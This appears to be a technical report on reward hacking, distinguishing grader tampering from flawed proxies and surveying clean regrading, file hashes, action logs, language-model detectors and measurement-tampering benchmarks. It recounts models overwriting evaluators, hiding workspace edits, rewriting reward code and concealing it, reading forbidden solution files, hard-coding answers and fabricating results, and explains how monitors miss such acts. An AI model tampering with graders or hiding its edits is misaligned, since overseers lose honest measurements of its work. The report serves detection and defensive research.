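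Aouad and colleagues tested the data limit with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for M itself. ln M explained 99.0%, too close to √(ln M) to tell which fits better for that proxy, but √(ln M) predicted better for the two larger proxies. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled answers, so they have not yet tested the law on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

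### Why one curve fits both causes

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the policy writes answers and a frozen reward model scores them. Even a much more capable policy could affect the score only by writing different answers, because it cannot alter the reward model, the text the model receives or the score it produces. The observed score therefore equals the clean score on every answer, and the whole gap between proxy and gold scores is proxy divergence. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to cover policies that actively manipulate the proxy, and they warn that such policies may break the trends.

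An agent that can reach its grader can nevertheless produce the same curve by tampering. Suppose a coding model's attempts are correct 20% of the time and wrong 79% of the time, and that the tests judge both accurately, giving 1 and 0. In the remaining 1%, the model submits a useless program and overwrites its score with a 2. Best-of-n sampling picks a tampered attempt whenever there is one, and otherwise a correct attempt if there is one. The chance of ending up with a correct program is then 0.99ⁿ − 0.79ⁿ, which gives these averages:

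| Attempts (n) | Observed score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The observed score rises steadily while the gold score rises and then collapses, as in Gao and colleagues' plots. Suppose instead that the model never tampers with its score, but 1% of its attempts are useless programs with a feature that the intact grader mistakenly rewards with a 2. Every number in the table would stay the same. The curves show the gap and where it opens, but not which of these two models produced it.

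*SimHack* nearly makes this comparison with trained models. Its two environments use the same pool of coding problems and the same reward, which gives 0.5 points if the code compiles and 3 more if it passes either the full test suite or a weaker check. In one environment, the weaker check runs a test function that the model may write itself, which allows manipulation because the model can replace its grader. In the other, the weaker check runs only the examples printed in the prompt, which allows proxy divergence because the model can memorize their answers. Both loopholes give useless code the full 3.5 points.

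Papers have not always given the two cases in such a pair different labels either. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) contains a boat race much like CoastRunners and a garden where an agent earns reward for each tomato plant that it sees as watered. One square in the garden changes what the agent sees so that every plant looks watered. In both environments a separate performance measure exposes the failure, and the paper classifies both as reward gaming. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) keeps that label for the boat race but classifies the garden as tampering.

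### Do any features of the curve give tampering away?

Even a sudden jump, which looks like the most promising sign of manipulated measurement, can come from a flawed proxy. An agent that discovers how to overwrite its score might suddenly start getting full marks, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found equally abrupt changes where no agent had tampered with anything. In one of their simulations, a policy controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short commutes, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small neural networks learned to merge. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp, which let the more numerous highway cars keep their speed and left the merging car's passengers stuck. The average speed rose and commutes got longer, although the simulator measured the speed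 correctly throughout.

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four environments. The true reward fell in five cases, abruptly in four of them. The abrupt drops occurred as the networks grew larger, so they don't directly show what happens during a single training run.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a language-model judge a known flaw by adding a bonus whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. In five of the six, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 training steps of when the researchers dated the start of hacking. The judge applied its flawed standard as built, so these were all cases of proxy divergence, not manipulated measurement.

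The exception was a bonus for a rigid output format, which spread slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained model for that format, it succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference to the speed. The steepness of a jump seems to depend on how easily the policy can produce the rewarded behavior. If the same holds for tampering, a hack that replaces a single function would spread faster than one that takes many careful steps. The tampering in the table above produces no jump, because the chance of including a tampered attempt rises gradually with sample size.

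Distance from normal behavior is no more reliable. Pan and colleagues built detectors that measured how far a policy's actions departed from those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each detector they reported performed close to chance on at least one task. Even if a detector did find a departure, it would not show whether the cause was a flawed proxy or manipulated measurement.

A maximum score is also ambiguous. An evaluator that o3 has replaced returns success every time, but GenProg's empty list also passed every test, and those tests were intact. Memorizing the examples in *SimHack*'s second environment earns the maximum reward too. Tampering can also produce a lower score, since an agent might change only some of the tests. A maximum score is somewhat more useful as evidence when it comes from a reward model whose scores normally vary from answer to answer. Exactly the same score on thousands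 of different answers would suggest that something had bypassed the model, although a phrase that overwhelms the model could have a similar effect.

The third candidate is a score that no longer depends on task difficulty. Suppose honest attempts succeed on 90% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. If a policy replaces the evaluator whenever its own solution fails, both figures become 100%. A policy that exploits a checker that tests only format, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did with its invented summary, can also score as well on hard tasks as on easy ones. A flat score across difficulty levels is good evidence that the grader has stopped measuring ability, and a developer can look for it without a gold evaluator. However, either a flawed proxy or manipulated measurement could produce it.

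### Adding the clean score

A third curve separates the two causes. It plots the clean score, which comes from running the intact grader on the same saved outputs somewhere the policy cannot interfere. The gap between the proxy score and the clean score measures manipulation, and the gap between the clean score and the gold score measures proxy divergence.

In the coding example, the clean curve coincides with the gold curve if the model overwrites its score, and with the observed curve if it exploits the grader. If half of the 1% overwrote the score and the other half exploited the grader, the clean score at n = 100 would be 1.00, midway between the observed 1.63 and the gold 0.37, and each cause would account for about 0.63 of the gap. The clean curve can also show that one problem began before the other, which the observed and gold curves alone cannot.

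Real cases can be mixed in this way. In an environment from *MONA* (2025), an agent earns 1 point for every box it pushes into a hole, and the episode ends as soon as a camera detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, so their ideal reward gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for each additional box. An agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes. Its observed reward is then 2 and its ideal reward is 0, not counting a small penalty for each step.

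*MONA* calls the observed reward misspecified, while *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) calls the behavior sensor tampering. The latter reports a hacking rate of 91.5% under ordinary reinforcement learning. If the camera counts as part of the grader, both descriptions are partly right. With the camera unblocked, the episode would have ended after the first box with a score of 1. One point of the gap therefore comes from blocking the camera, and the other point comes from rewarding a second box.

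Papers define "clean" differently, so a curve with that label may not be the one a developer needs. Wang, Hao and colleagues use "clean reward" for the judge's score without the added bonus. Because they built the bonus into the grader, that score is a gold score in this report's terms, and the clean score is the one that includes the bonus.

Three curves, like the score identity, do not reveal interference that leaves the score unchanged. In *SimHack*'s first environment, for instance, some programs passed the full test suite even though the model had written a test function that would pass almost anything.

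The gold evaluator can also share the grader's weakness. When Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a model with the bonus for self-praise on an instruction-following dataset, its score on a strict test of instruction-following fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, rose from 10.3 to 10.5. A developer who had used Arena-Hard as the gold evaluator would have seen no decline. The researchers suspect that its judge favored the same habits that the training had rewarded.

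An error in the gold evaluator affects only the estimate of proxy divergence. The gap between observed and clean scores does not depend on the gold evaluator, so a developer can measure manipulation without first deciding what counts as good work.

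## Checking whether the agent interfered with the grader's code or files

When the grader is software, investigators can usually measure the score without tampering by regrading the finished work in an environment the agent never had access to. If the new score is lower than the recorded one, the likely explanations are tampering, random variation in the grader, and a difference between the two environments.

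### Regrading the work

Clean regrading works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, store a copy of the checks, the test data and the original environment where the agent can't reach them.
2. When the agent finishes, export only the files that the task asked for. Leave behind installed packages, changed settings and running processes.
3. Build a fresh environment from the stored copy and run the original checks on the exported files.
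4. Compare the new score with the recorded one, task by task.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) separates the agent from the grader in 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. The benchmark freezes only the files that each task names as deliverables. A separate verifier with no network access then scores those files with its own copy of the checking code.

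Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for training. On software tasks, the language model Beam submitted a patch (a list of changes to the code), and a separate environment applied it and ran the tests. On command-line tasks, Reflection at first ran the agent and the verifier in the same environment, but found that this was generally not robust to reward hacking and separated them.

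The export step also needs protection, because a patch that edits the tests would bring that edit into the fresh environment. For some of its tasks, Reflection added guards that reject unauthorized changes to the settings that select which tests run. In an OWE-Bench trial, a model called Inkling edited the script that collects an agent's changes, to hide changes it had made outside the permitted folders. The collection script should therefore run from outside the agent's workspace too.

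A submitted program can also interfere while the verifier runs it. The evolved program that deleted the files holding the correct answers did so at this stage, so it could do the same in a fresh environment. To prevent this, the verifier can deny the program write access to the checks, the expected answers and the score, and start a new environment for each submission.

Developers can test a verifier before they rely on it. Cole and colleagues confirmed that a missing submission got the lowest score and that the unchanged starting files got the expected baseline. They also told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the engineering work, and in some trials gave them the verifier's source code. For its command-line tasks, Reflection required a reference solution to score 1 in all five runs and a script that did nothing to score 0 in all five. It then had an adversarial agent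 try to get full marks with a wrong or incomplete solution, and discarded every task where the agent succeeded. This filter removes tasks with weak tests as well as tasks with exposed graders, so it reduces both causes of reward hacking.

### What a lower clean score shows

Random variation in the grader can produce many false alarms when tampering is rare. Suppose 1,000 runs pass, ten of them because the agent edited the tests. The other 990 solutions are correct, but the tests fail a correct solution at random 2% of the time. When investigators regrade all 1,000 runs with the original tests, the ten tampered runs fail and so do about 20 correct ones, so only a third of the failures come from tampering. If they regrade those failures twice more, a correct solution has an 8 in a million chance of failing all three times, so almost every run that still fails was tampered with.

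Graders that give a continuous score need a measured noise level. For one OWE-Bench task, which involves sizing the parts of concrete buildings, Cole and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.045 for score differences, where the maximum score is 1. A fall of 0.05 in a single run would therefore mean little, but an average fall of 0.05 over 100 runs would be about 11 times its standard error. The grader for their page-layout task is exact, so any fall in score there would need an explanation.

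Scores tend to fall slightly when investigators regrade only the highest-scoring runs, even without tampering, because some of those runs scored highly by luck. On the concrete task, picking the better of two runs by their noisy grades overstated the chosen run's score by 0.007.

Repeated grading doesn't help with differences between environments, because a correct program that depends on a package the agent legitimately installed will fail in the fresh environment every time. Investigators can check for this by running the untouched checks in a copy of the agent's final environment. If the program fails there too, the recorded pass probably came from altered checks or an altered record. If it passes, the cause is something else in that environment. It could be a harmless package or a modified test runner, so investigators have to look at what the agent changed.

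During training, Reflection used a warning sign that was easier to check. It looked for identical or very similar patches that received different grades. The quality of the work can't explain such a difference, but noise may explain it as easily as interference can.

Once investigators have ruled out noise and differences between environments, any remaining drop in score under clean regrading is due to measurement manipulation. A score that survives clean regrading reflects either real success or proxy divergence. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. The model read the submission checker, worked out that the checker never loaded the classifier, and submitted made-up figures with an empty model file. An untouched copy of the checker would pass the same submission. The benchmark caught the cheat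 with a more demanding evaluation, which recomputed the figures on hidden data.

For the same reason, a lower score on new test cases is not a sign of tampering. Cole and colleagues' verifier scored the final work on 21 tasks twice, once on cases the agents had been given and once on hidden cases. Scores on the hidden cases were 18 points lower on average, out of 100. The same isolated verifier produced both scores, so tampering can't explain the gap.

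### What file checks and action logs add

Clean regrading misses tampering that made no difference to the score. Investigators can find some of it with *hashes*, short fingerprints that change whenever a file's contents change. They compute the hashes of the grader's files before the run and again afterwards. Thaman's benchmark does this for protected files, and also logs every command the agent runs and every file it reads or writes. The three checks have different blind spots:

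| What the agent did | Clean regrading | Hashes after the run | Action log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a test so that a wrong program passed | Score falls | Changed | Shows the edit |
| Edited a test, though its program was correct anyway | Same score | Changed | Shows the edit |
| Edited a test, got a pass recorded, then restored the test | Score falls | Unchanged | Shows both changes |
| Read the expected answers and submitted them | Same score | Unchanged | Shows the read, if the log covers reads |
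| Wrote a wrong program that the original tests accept | Same score | Unchanged | Shows ordinary coding |

Logs cover the most cases, but someone has to interpret them. Cole and colleagues counted an exploit attempt only when the agent took an action whose purpose was clear from the commands. They did not require the agent to have stated its intention, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. That choice seems justified, since 28% of the exploit episodes that Thaman found in models with visible reasoning contained no explicit rationale. Cole and colleagues left out 11 borderline cases, such as one in which an agent ran its own development measurements through an edited copy of a checker.

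Thaman instead used fixed rules. For example, writing to any file in the task folder counts as attempted tampering. To validate the rules, Thaman read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms: the agent had listed a folder's contents but hadn't used what it found. None of the unflagged runs contained an exploit, but a sample of 50 can't rule out exploits in almost 6% of all unflagged runs. Because most runs are unflagged, missed exploits at that rate would nearly double the benchmark's average exploit rate of 6.5%. Thaman therefore treats the reported rates as lower bounds.

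Language models can read far more logs than people can. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, tested six of them as detectors on 5,021 labelled responses. The labels come from a larger collection that combines eleven datasets into six categories, which don't line up neatly with the two causes:

| Category | Example | Cause of the inflated score |
|---|---|---|
| Output style gaming | Filling a reference letter with superlatives because the score counts positive words | Proxy divergence |
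| Sycophancy | Agreeing with the user whatever the facts | Proxy divergence |
| Evaluation gaming | Hard-coding the expected answers, or modifying a test | Proxy divergence for hard-coding, manipulation for the modified test |
| Environment exploitation | Changing a timeout so that a failing check passes | Manipulation |
| Reward tampering | Replacing the verification function with one that always passes | Manipulation |
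| Deception | Reading a puzzle's answer from a file and inventing plausible guesses | Depends on what the agent concealed |

Under these labels, counting "reward tampering" cases would miss modified tests and altered timeouts, which this report treats as manipulated measurement, while counting "evaluation gaming" cases would mix manipulated measurement with flawed proxies.

Of the detectors tested on every source, the four strongest correctly classified 98–100% of the reward-tampering examples, 79–92% of the evaluation-gaming examples, and only 54–72% of the environment-exploitation examples, though that last category had at most 43 examples. The reward-tampering result probably overstates their ability to detect tampering. The category has 334 examples, exactly as many as the benchmark took from Khalifa and colleagues' Countdown-Code, where the cheat is to rewrite the test file, so the high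 accuracy may only reflect how easy that one conspicuous trick is to recognize.

These four detectors did worse on the two datasets of long tool-use transcripts, which most resemble an agent's logs. Their accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 points lower than on the other sources, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in several other ways, so length and tool use may not be the cause. A language model is therefore useful for choosing which runs people should examine, but if it doesn't flag a run, that is weak evidence that the run contains no hack.

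Another of their experiments supports judging agents mainly by what they do. They measured how often a detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, rated a hack as more suspicious than a clean response, where guessing would give 50%. It did so 97.7% of the time with full transcripts, 95.0% with the model's reasoning removed, and 64.5% with the reasoning alone.

### Attempted and effective tampering

An agent can try to tamper with a grader and fail, so an attempt is evidence about the agent's behavior but does not show that the score was affected. Evidence of that comes from a gap between the observed and clean scores. OWE-Bench reports tampering attempts without such a gap.

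Fourteen models each tried all 26 tasks eight times, for 2,912 trials. Language models reviewed every trial, and Cole and colleagues counted a finding only after people had checked it. They found exploit attempts in 38 trials, or 1.3%. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the verifier used its own untouched code.

Most of the other exploits failed too. In seven trials, Gemini 4 Argon hard-coded shortcuts for functions in the public test programs, and all seven failed the hidden checks. GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to reconstruct hidden answers by guessing the random seeds that had generated them.

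Eight exploits still earned some reward under the clean verifier because none of them involved tampering with the grader. Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero. In six of the eight, the agent was supposed to write a program that converts unfamiliar engineering drawings into 3D models, but its program returned stored copies of public examples. In the other two, the agent kept working memory outside the permitted workspace. Setting these scores to zero brings the benchmark closer to the intended value, but it is a separate correction from clean regrading. The researchers released the original scores alongside their audit, so others can tell the two corrections apart.

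The OWE-Bench result shows that isolation worked against the tampering these agents tried. It doesn't show how much the same actions would have raised scores with an exposed grader, because the benchmark didn't include one. A developer can measure this by recording two scores for each run, one from a copy of the grader left in the workspace and one from the isolated verifier.

Isolating the verifier during training doesn't guarantee that a model will stop trying to cheat. Beam learned its software tasks with a separate verifier, yet Cole and colleagues counted exploit attempts in 9 of its 208 trials. In four of these, it renamed unchanged starter code to get past a check on submissions, and scored zero. Training might reinforce a failed attempt. If an agent edits a test and also writes a correct solution, the isolated verifier gives full marks, and the training algorithm makes everything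 the agent did in that run more likely, including the edit.

In addition to isolation, Reflection had a language-model judge examine both the verifier and each submission that passed the tests. Any submission the judge classified as a successful hack received zero reward. This can catch wrong programs that exploit weak tests, which isolation alone would let through. But the judge becomes part of the grader, so any mistake it makes consistently is a new flaw the policy can exploit. An audit limited to the submitted code could also miss a failed edit the agent left in its workspace.

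### How often agents try

The first measurements came from a deliberately artificial experiment, described in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024). A language model trained on increasingly gameable tasks sometimes rewrote its own reward code. Early tasks rewarded the model for echoing a user's political views, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete.

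The model rewrote the reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote the reward code in 100,000 trials, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Training the model not to be sycophantic substantially reduced the tampering.

The 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* considers this evidence weak and objects that such a training sequence may not arise naturally. Its three raters independently marked the experiment "proceed with caution" on whether it measures what it claims to, whether it covers the whole phenomenon and whether the result would generalize. Anthropic had acknowledged many of these limitations, including that the researchers told the model it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for planning.

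The objection to the training sequence is fair, but later evidence partly answers it. METR had not put o3 through any such curriculum, yet o3 replaced METR's evaluation function, so models clearly do tamper outside this setting. It is less certain that they do so because they learned milder forms of cheating.

Thaman measured exploits on more ordinary work, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. In the standard version, the workspace contained checking scripts and other material that agents could misuse. Thaman describes this setup as common practice in public benchmarks. Among 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, the exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions of the tasks, the rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2% for the two Claude models and 22.3% for R1-Zero.

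Tampering made up 19% of these exploits. The largest category, at 31%, was skipping required steps, for example by fabricating an intermediate result. Another 24% involved reading leaked information. If these proportions hold for the average exploit rate of 6.5%, agents tampered in a little over 1% of runs.

Thaman then hardened the environment by protecting the grader's files, removing the leaked information, randomizing intermediate outputs and verifying each step. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% to 82.8%). Some of the fall in exploits was automatic, because agents could no longer read files that had been removed.

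Researchers can also count reward hacks by planting files. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks. A monitoring program flagged every time the agent opened or changed these files. Roth and colleagues call the flags "sound but not complete" because each one records a real access, but an agent that cheats in some other way leaves no flag. They therefore present their rates as lower bounds on reward hacking.

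The rates were still high. With no warning in the prompt, the five models opened the planted files in 22.7% (Kimi K3) to 47.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of runs. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions reduced the rate to between 11.8% and 25.0% for four models, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. When the prompt told the models not to read the folder, three never opened the files, but GLM-5.2 still did in 4.5% of runs and Gemini in 16.3%. In one of these runs, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the ban covered reading the files but not running them.

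These flags show that an agent accessed the files, but not what it intended. Roth and colleagues say that a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the text they print only describes the folder as holding reference solutions and tests. Without a warning in the prompt, an agent could reasonably take such files for ordinary project material. In one run with no warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference implementation and offered to redo the work without it. The rates are lower bounds on reward hacking only if every such access counts as a hack.

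They also don't measure tampering with the real grader, which scored the work as usual, so clean regrading would leave these scores unchanged. Using leaked answers is a borderline case that may not fit either cause.

Hacking rates from different benchmarks are not comparable, because benchmarks differ in the opportunities to hack and in which acts count as hacking. Roth and colleagues checked this by running four of their models on two other benchmarks. The models hacked 78–100% of tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating. They hacked at most 2% of tasks on EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking by coding agents.

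## Detecting manipulated sensors when no clean reading exists

Investigators can regrade a saved program by rerunning tests on it, but if a robot covered the camera during yesterday's delivery, they can't film that delivery again. When a measurement comes from a camera, another physical sensor or a one-time event, the observed score may be the only one available. Investigators then have to infer tampering from other evidence, mainly how consistent several measurements of the same event are.

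Investigators can sometimes test the sensor itself afterwards. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) describes a check for the radiation detectors used in nuclear arms control. An inspector runs a detector under randomly chosen settings and compares the results with those of another unit of the same type. Manufacturing differences and wear can also change the results, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. A check like this would also miss interference that left the device unaltered, such as holding a photograph in front of a camera and then removing it.

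### An example with three sensors

Suppose a robot has to put a part in a bin. A camera, a scale and a barcode reader each report 1 if the part seems to be in the bin and 0 if it doesn't. The robot could instead hold a photograph in front of the camera, press on the scale and show the reader a copied barcode.

In 1,000 runs, the robot delivers the part 600 times and honestly fails 300 times. In the other 100 runs it leaves the part where it was and tries to fool all three sensors, succeeding with each one 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the sensors make no errors of their own, the expected readings are:

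| Readings | Part delivered | Honest failure | Attempted tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three 1s | 600 | 0 | 51 |
| Two 1s | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| One 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| No 1s | 0 | 300 | 1 |

Every disagreement among the sensors reveals partial tampering. When all three read 1, the readings can't show whether the delivery is real, and 51 of the 651 runs with these readings are fakes.

The disagreements help investigators estimate how many fakes there are. If the robot fools each sensor with probability q, the ratio of runs with two 1s to runs with one is q/(1 − q), which is 4 here. The ratio of tampered runs with three 1s to runs with two is a third of that, so there should be about 38.4 × 4/3, or 51, tampered runs with three 1s. This estimate doesn't identify which runs are fake, and it assumes that the robot fools the sensors independently. A dummy part with the right look, weight and barcode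 would fool all three at once and leave no disagreement.

More reliable tampering also produces fewer disagreements between sensors. If the robot fooled each sensor 99% of the time, 97 of its 100 attempts would produce three 1s and only 3 would produce a disagreement. A fall in disagreements can therefore mean that the robot has stopped tampering or has become better at it. Sensor faults also cause disagreements, in about 27 of the 900 honest runs if each sensor is wrong 1% of the time.

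### A benchmark for falsified measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents datasets for testing whether a detector can find tampering among cases where every measurement looks good. Each example has a text describing a situation, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. In the *trusted set*, the situations are simple enough for people to rule out tampering, so the measurements always match the outcome. The larger *untrusted set* contains harder situations, some with tampering. A detector can learn from the measurements in both sets, but it never sees the true outcomes in the untrusted set.

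A developer might get such data from the history of a model's training. People understand what the model is doing while it imitates human demonstrations, but they may no longer understand it after reinforcement learning.

When all of an example's measurements are positive, Roger and colleagues call it a *real positive* if the outcome is good and a *fake positive* if the outcome is bad. They score detectors by AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

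| Dataset | Text | Measurements | Source of fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A Python program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault | The vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and its printed contents | Decoys or altered code imitate a missing diamond |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan to reach a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and transaction records | The AI forges the evidence |
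| Text properties | A passage and a list of conditional edits | Whether the edited passage contains positive emotion, predictions and a film reference | Other edits add features like those of the edit in question |
| Function correctness | A programming problem, some tests and a program | The result of each test | A wrong program passes every test |

The researchers constructed the discrepancies themselves instead of training an AI to tamper. For the diamond dataset, they wrote 29 easy action templates, which never produce a fake positive, and 76 hard ones. In one fake positive, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, while the protector's code makes the vault always report full shine and print the word "Diamond".

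These fakes include both causes of reward hacking. Code that changes what the vault prints is manipulation, but a wrong program that passes intact tests is proxy divergence. The benchmark compares measurements with the true outcome, so a detector can do well on it by recognizing false success, even if it can't identify the cause.

### How the detectors work

The detectors start from a language model that the researchers fine-tuned to predict the measurements from the text. To predict what a camera will show, the model may need to work out whether the diamond is still there and whether anyone has altered the camera. Its activations would then contain information about the true outcome, even though nobody labeled it. Roger and colleagues tried several ways to extract this information:

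1. The *evidence-of-tampering probe* is a linear probe that learns to tell untrusted examples with conflicting measurements from trusted examples, where the measurements always agree. The researchers then apply it to the untrusted positives, and those that resemble the conflicting examples are the suspected fakes.
2. The *dirtiness probe* learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives. It relies on fakes looking less like the trusted examples than real successes do.
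3. *Probing after concept erasure* first removes the direction in the activations that separates untrusted positives from other untrusted examples. A probe then learns to recognize success from the trusted set, without being able to use the removed direction.
4. *Exclusion fine-tuning* trains the model to predict each separate measurement on all the data, but trains its prediction that all of them will be positive only on data without untrusted positives. The hope is that this overall prediction will come to depend on the true outcome and ignore signs of tampering.

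In the robot example, the evidence-of-tampering probe would learn from the 48 disagreements to recognize a tampering plan, such as picking up a photograph, and would then check for the same signs in the 651 runs with three 1s. This works only if disagreement usually means tampering. In the function-correctness dataset, disagreement is weak evidence of tampering because an ordinary bug can make a program pass some tests and fail others.

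The researchers used two simple baselines. One trains a model on the trusted set alone, and the other uses the confidence of the model that predicts the measurements. The ceiling was a probe trained on the true outcomes.

Four techniques beat the baselines on the diamond dataset, including the evidence-of-tampering probe (0.93), the dirtiness probe (0.91) and exclusion fine-tuning (0.89). Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether these scores came close to the ceiling. On the stories, the evidence-of-tampering probe did best but fell well below a nearly perfect ceiling, while exclusion fine-tuning and the baselines did poorly. On text properties, the two probes beat the baselines but did not approach the ceiling. On function correctness, no technique clearly beat the baselines, and the underlying model was also poor at predicting the test results.

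On the diamonds, the detectors did about as well with action templates that were not in their training data. The researchers could also choose a threshold without true labels by fitting two overlapping normal curves to the detector's scores. They aimed for a threshold that would miss 5% of the fakes, and the two best probes missed 3.8% and 3.5%.

Even so, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 can raise many false alarms. If the scores of real and fake positives both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that misses 5% of the fakes also flags about a third of the real successes. That may be acceptable for filtering training data, since the developer only loses good examples, but an accusation of tampering in a single run would need more evidence.

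### Honest but unfamiliar behavior

The dirtiness probe responds to any difference between the trusted and untrusted sets, not only tampering. If the robot learned to toss the part into the bin, and no trusted run contained a toss, the probe might flag a successful delivery even though the robot hadn't tampered with the sensors.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* tries to avoid this by looking for unusual processing inside a model, whether or not the input is unusual. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In its example, a model predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Researchers first explain, in terms of the model's internal computation, why it predicts a diamond on camera in trusted cases. For each new case, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If a robber swaps the diamond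 for a replica between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the usual explanation no longer applies.

ARC recognized that a clever new defense of the diamond could also fall outside the usual explanation and look as suspicious as tampering. To tell the two apart, it proposed using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate. After a successful defense, however unusual, both sensors give good readings because the diamond is safe, whereas the readings have no such common cause if a robber falsifies each sensor separately. ARC put this proposal on hold because it first needed a workable definition of "explanation".

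It is also unclear whether an efficient method always exists. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* offers the Fermat primality test as a possible hard case. To test a number n, we pick a smaller positive integer a and check whether aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Primes always pass, but rare composites called Carmichael numbers also pass for every a that shares no prime factor with them. They pass for a different reason than primes do, much as a manipulated sensor can give the same reading as an intact one.

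In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler detectors that don't need a full explanation. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" name. They trained most of the detectors only on easy Alice questions, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob cases among hard questions. One method measured how far a case's activations were from the average activations on trusted cases, adjusting for the normal variation in each direction.

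On five kinds of arithmetic, the best detector for each model scored at least 0.976. On a sentiment task, the detectors averaged 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, about the same as guessing, although both models had learned the two behaviors. No detector worked across all the tasks and both models.

The experiment also shows how easily a detector can respond to unfamiliarity. An earlier version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting that the name Alice was missing. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on unseen names, Mistral's scores fell or stayed the same on every dataset except modular addition.

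EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the Llama results discouraging and reports that the group, where two of the three researchers worked, was giving this work lower priority. ARC also changed direction. According to its *Competing with sampling*, ARC turned in 2025 to the more specific goal of understanding a neural network's outputs better than random sampling can. There is therefore still no successor to the 2023 detectors that reliably separates tampering from legitimate novelty. Both models that Johnston and colleagues tested are small and old by current standards, so it is unclear how well the methods would work on a frontier model.

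### Worlds where researchers can see the tampering

Researchers can test detectors and training methods in a simulated world where they know every clean value. Kumar and colleagues built one such platform, REALab, where the simulator records each reward by setting the distance between two blocks. The agent reads its reward from that distance, so it can change its own reward by pushing a block. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones. The researchers measure the corruption by subtracting the reward the simulator wrote from the reward the agent read.

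In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained agents in REALab to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the written and read values ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
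|---|---|---|
| Trained on rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent in the first row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% indicates how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Without that baseline, the 6% in the last row would look like a small amount of deliberate tampering.

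The approval agents learn from ratings that already account for each action's long-term consequences, so they try to maximize only the next rating. They have no reason to go looking for a block, but they will grab one if their route to the apples passes close by.

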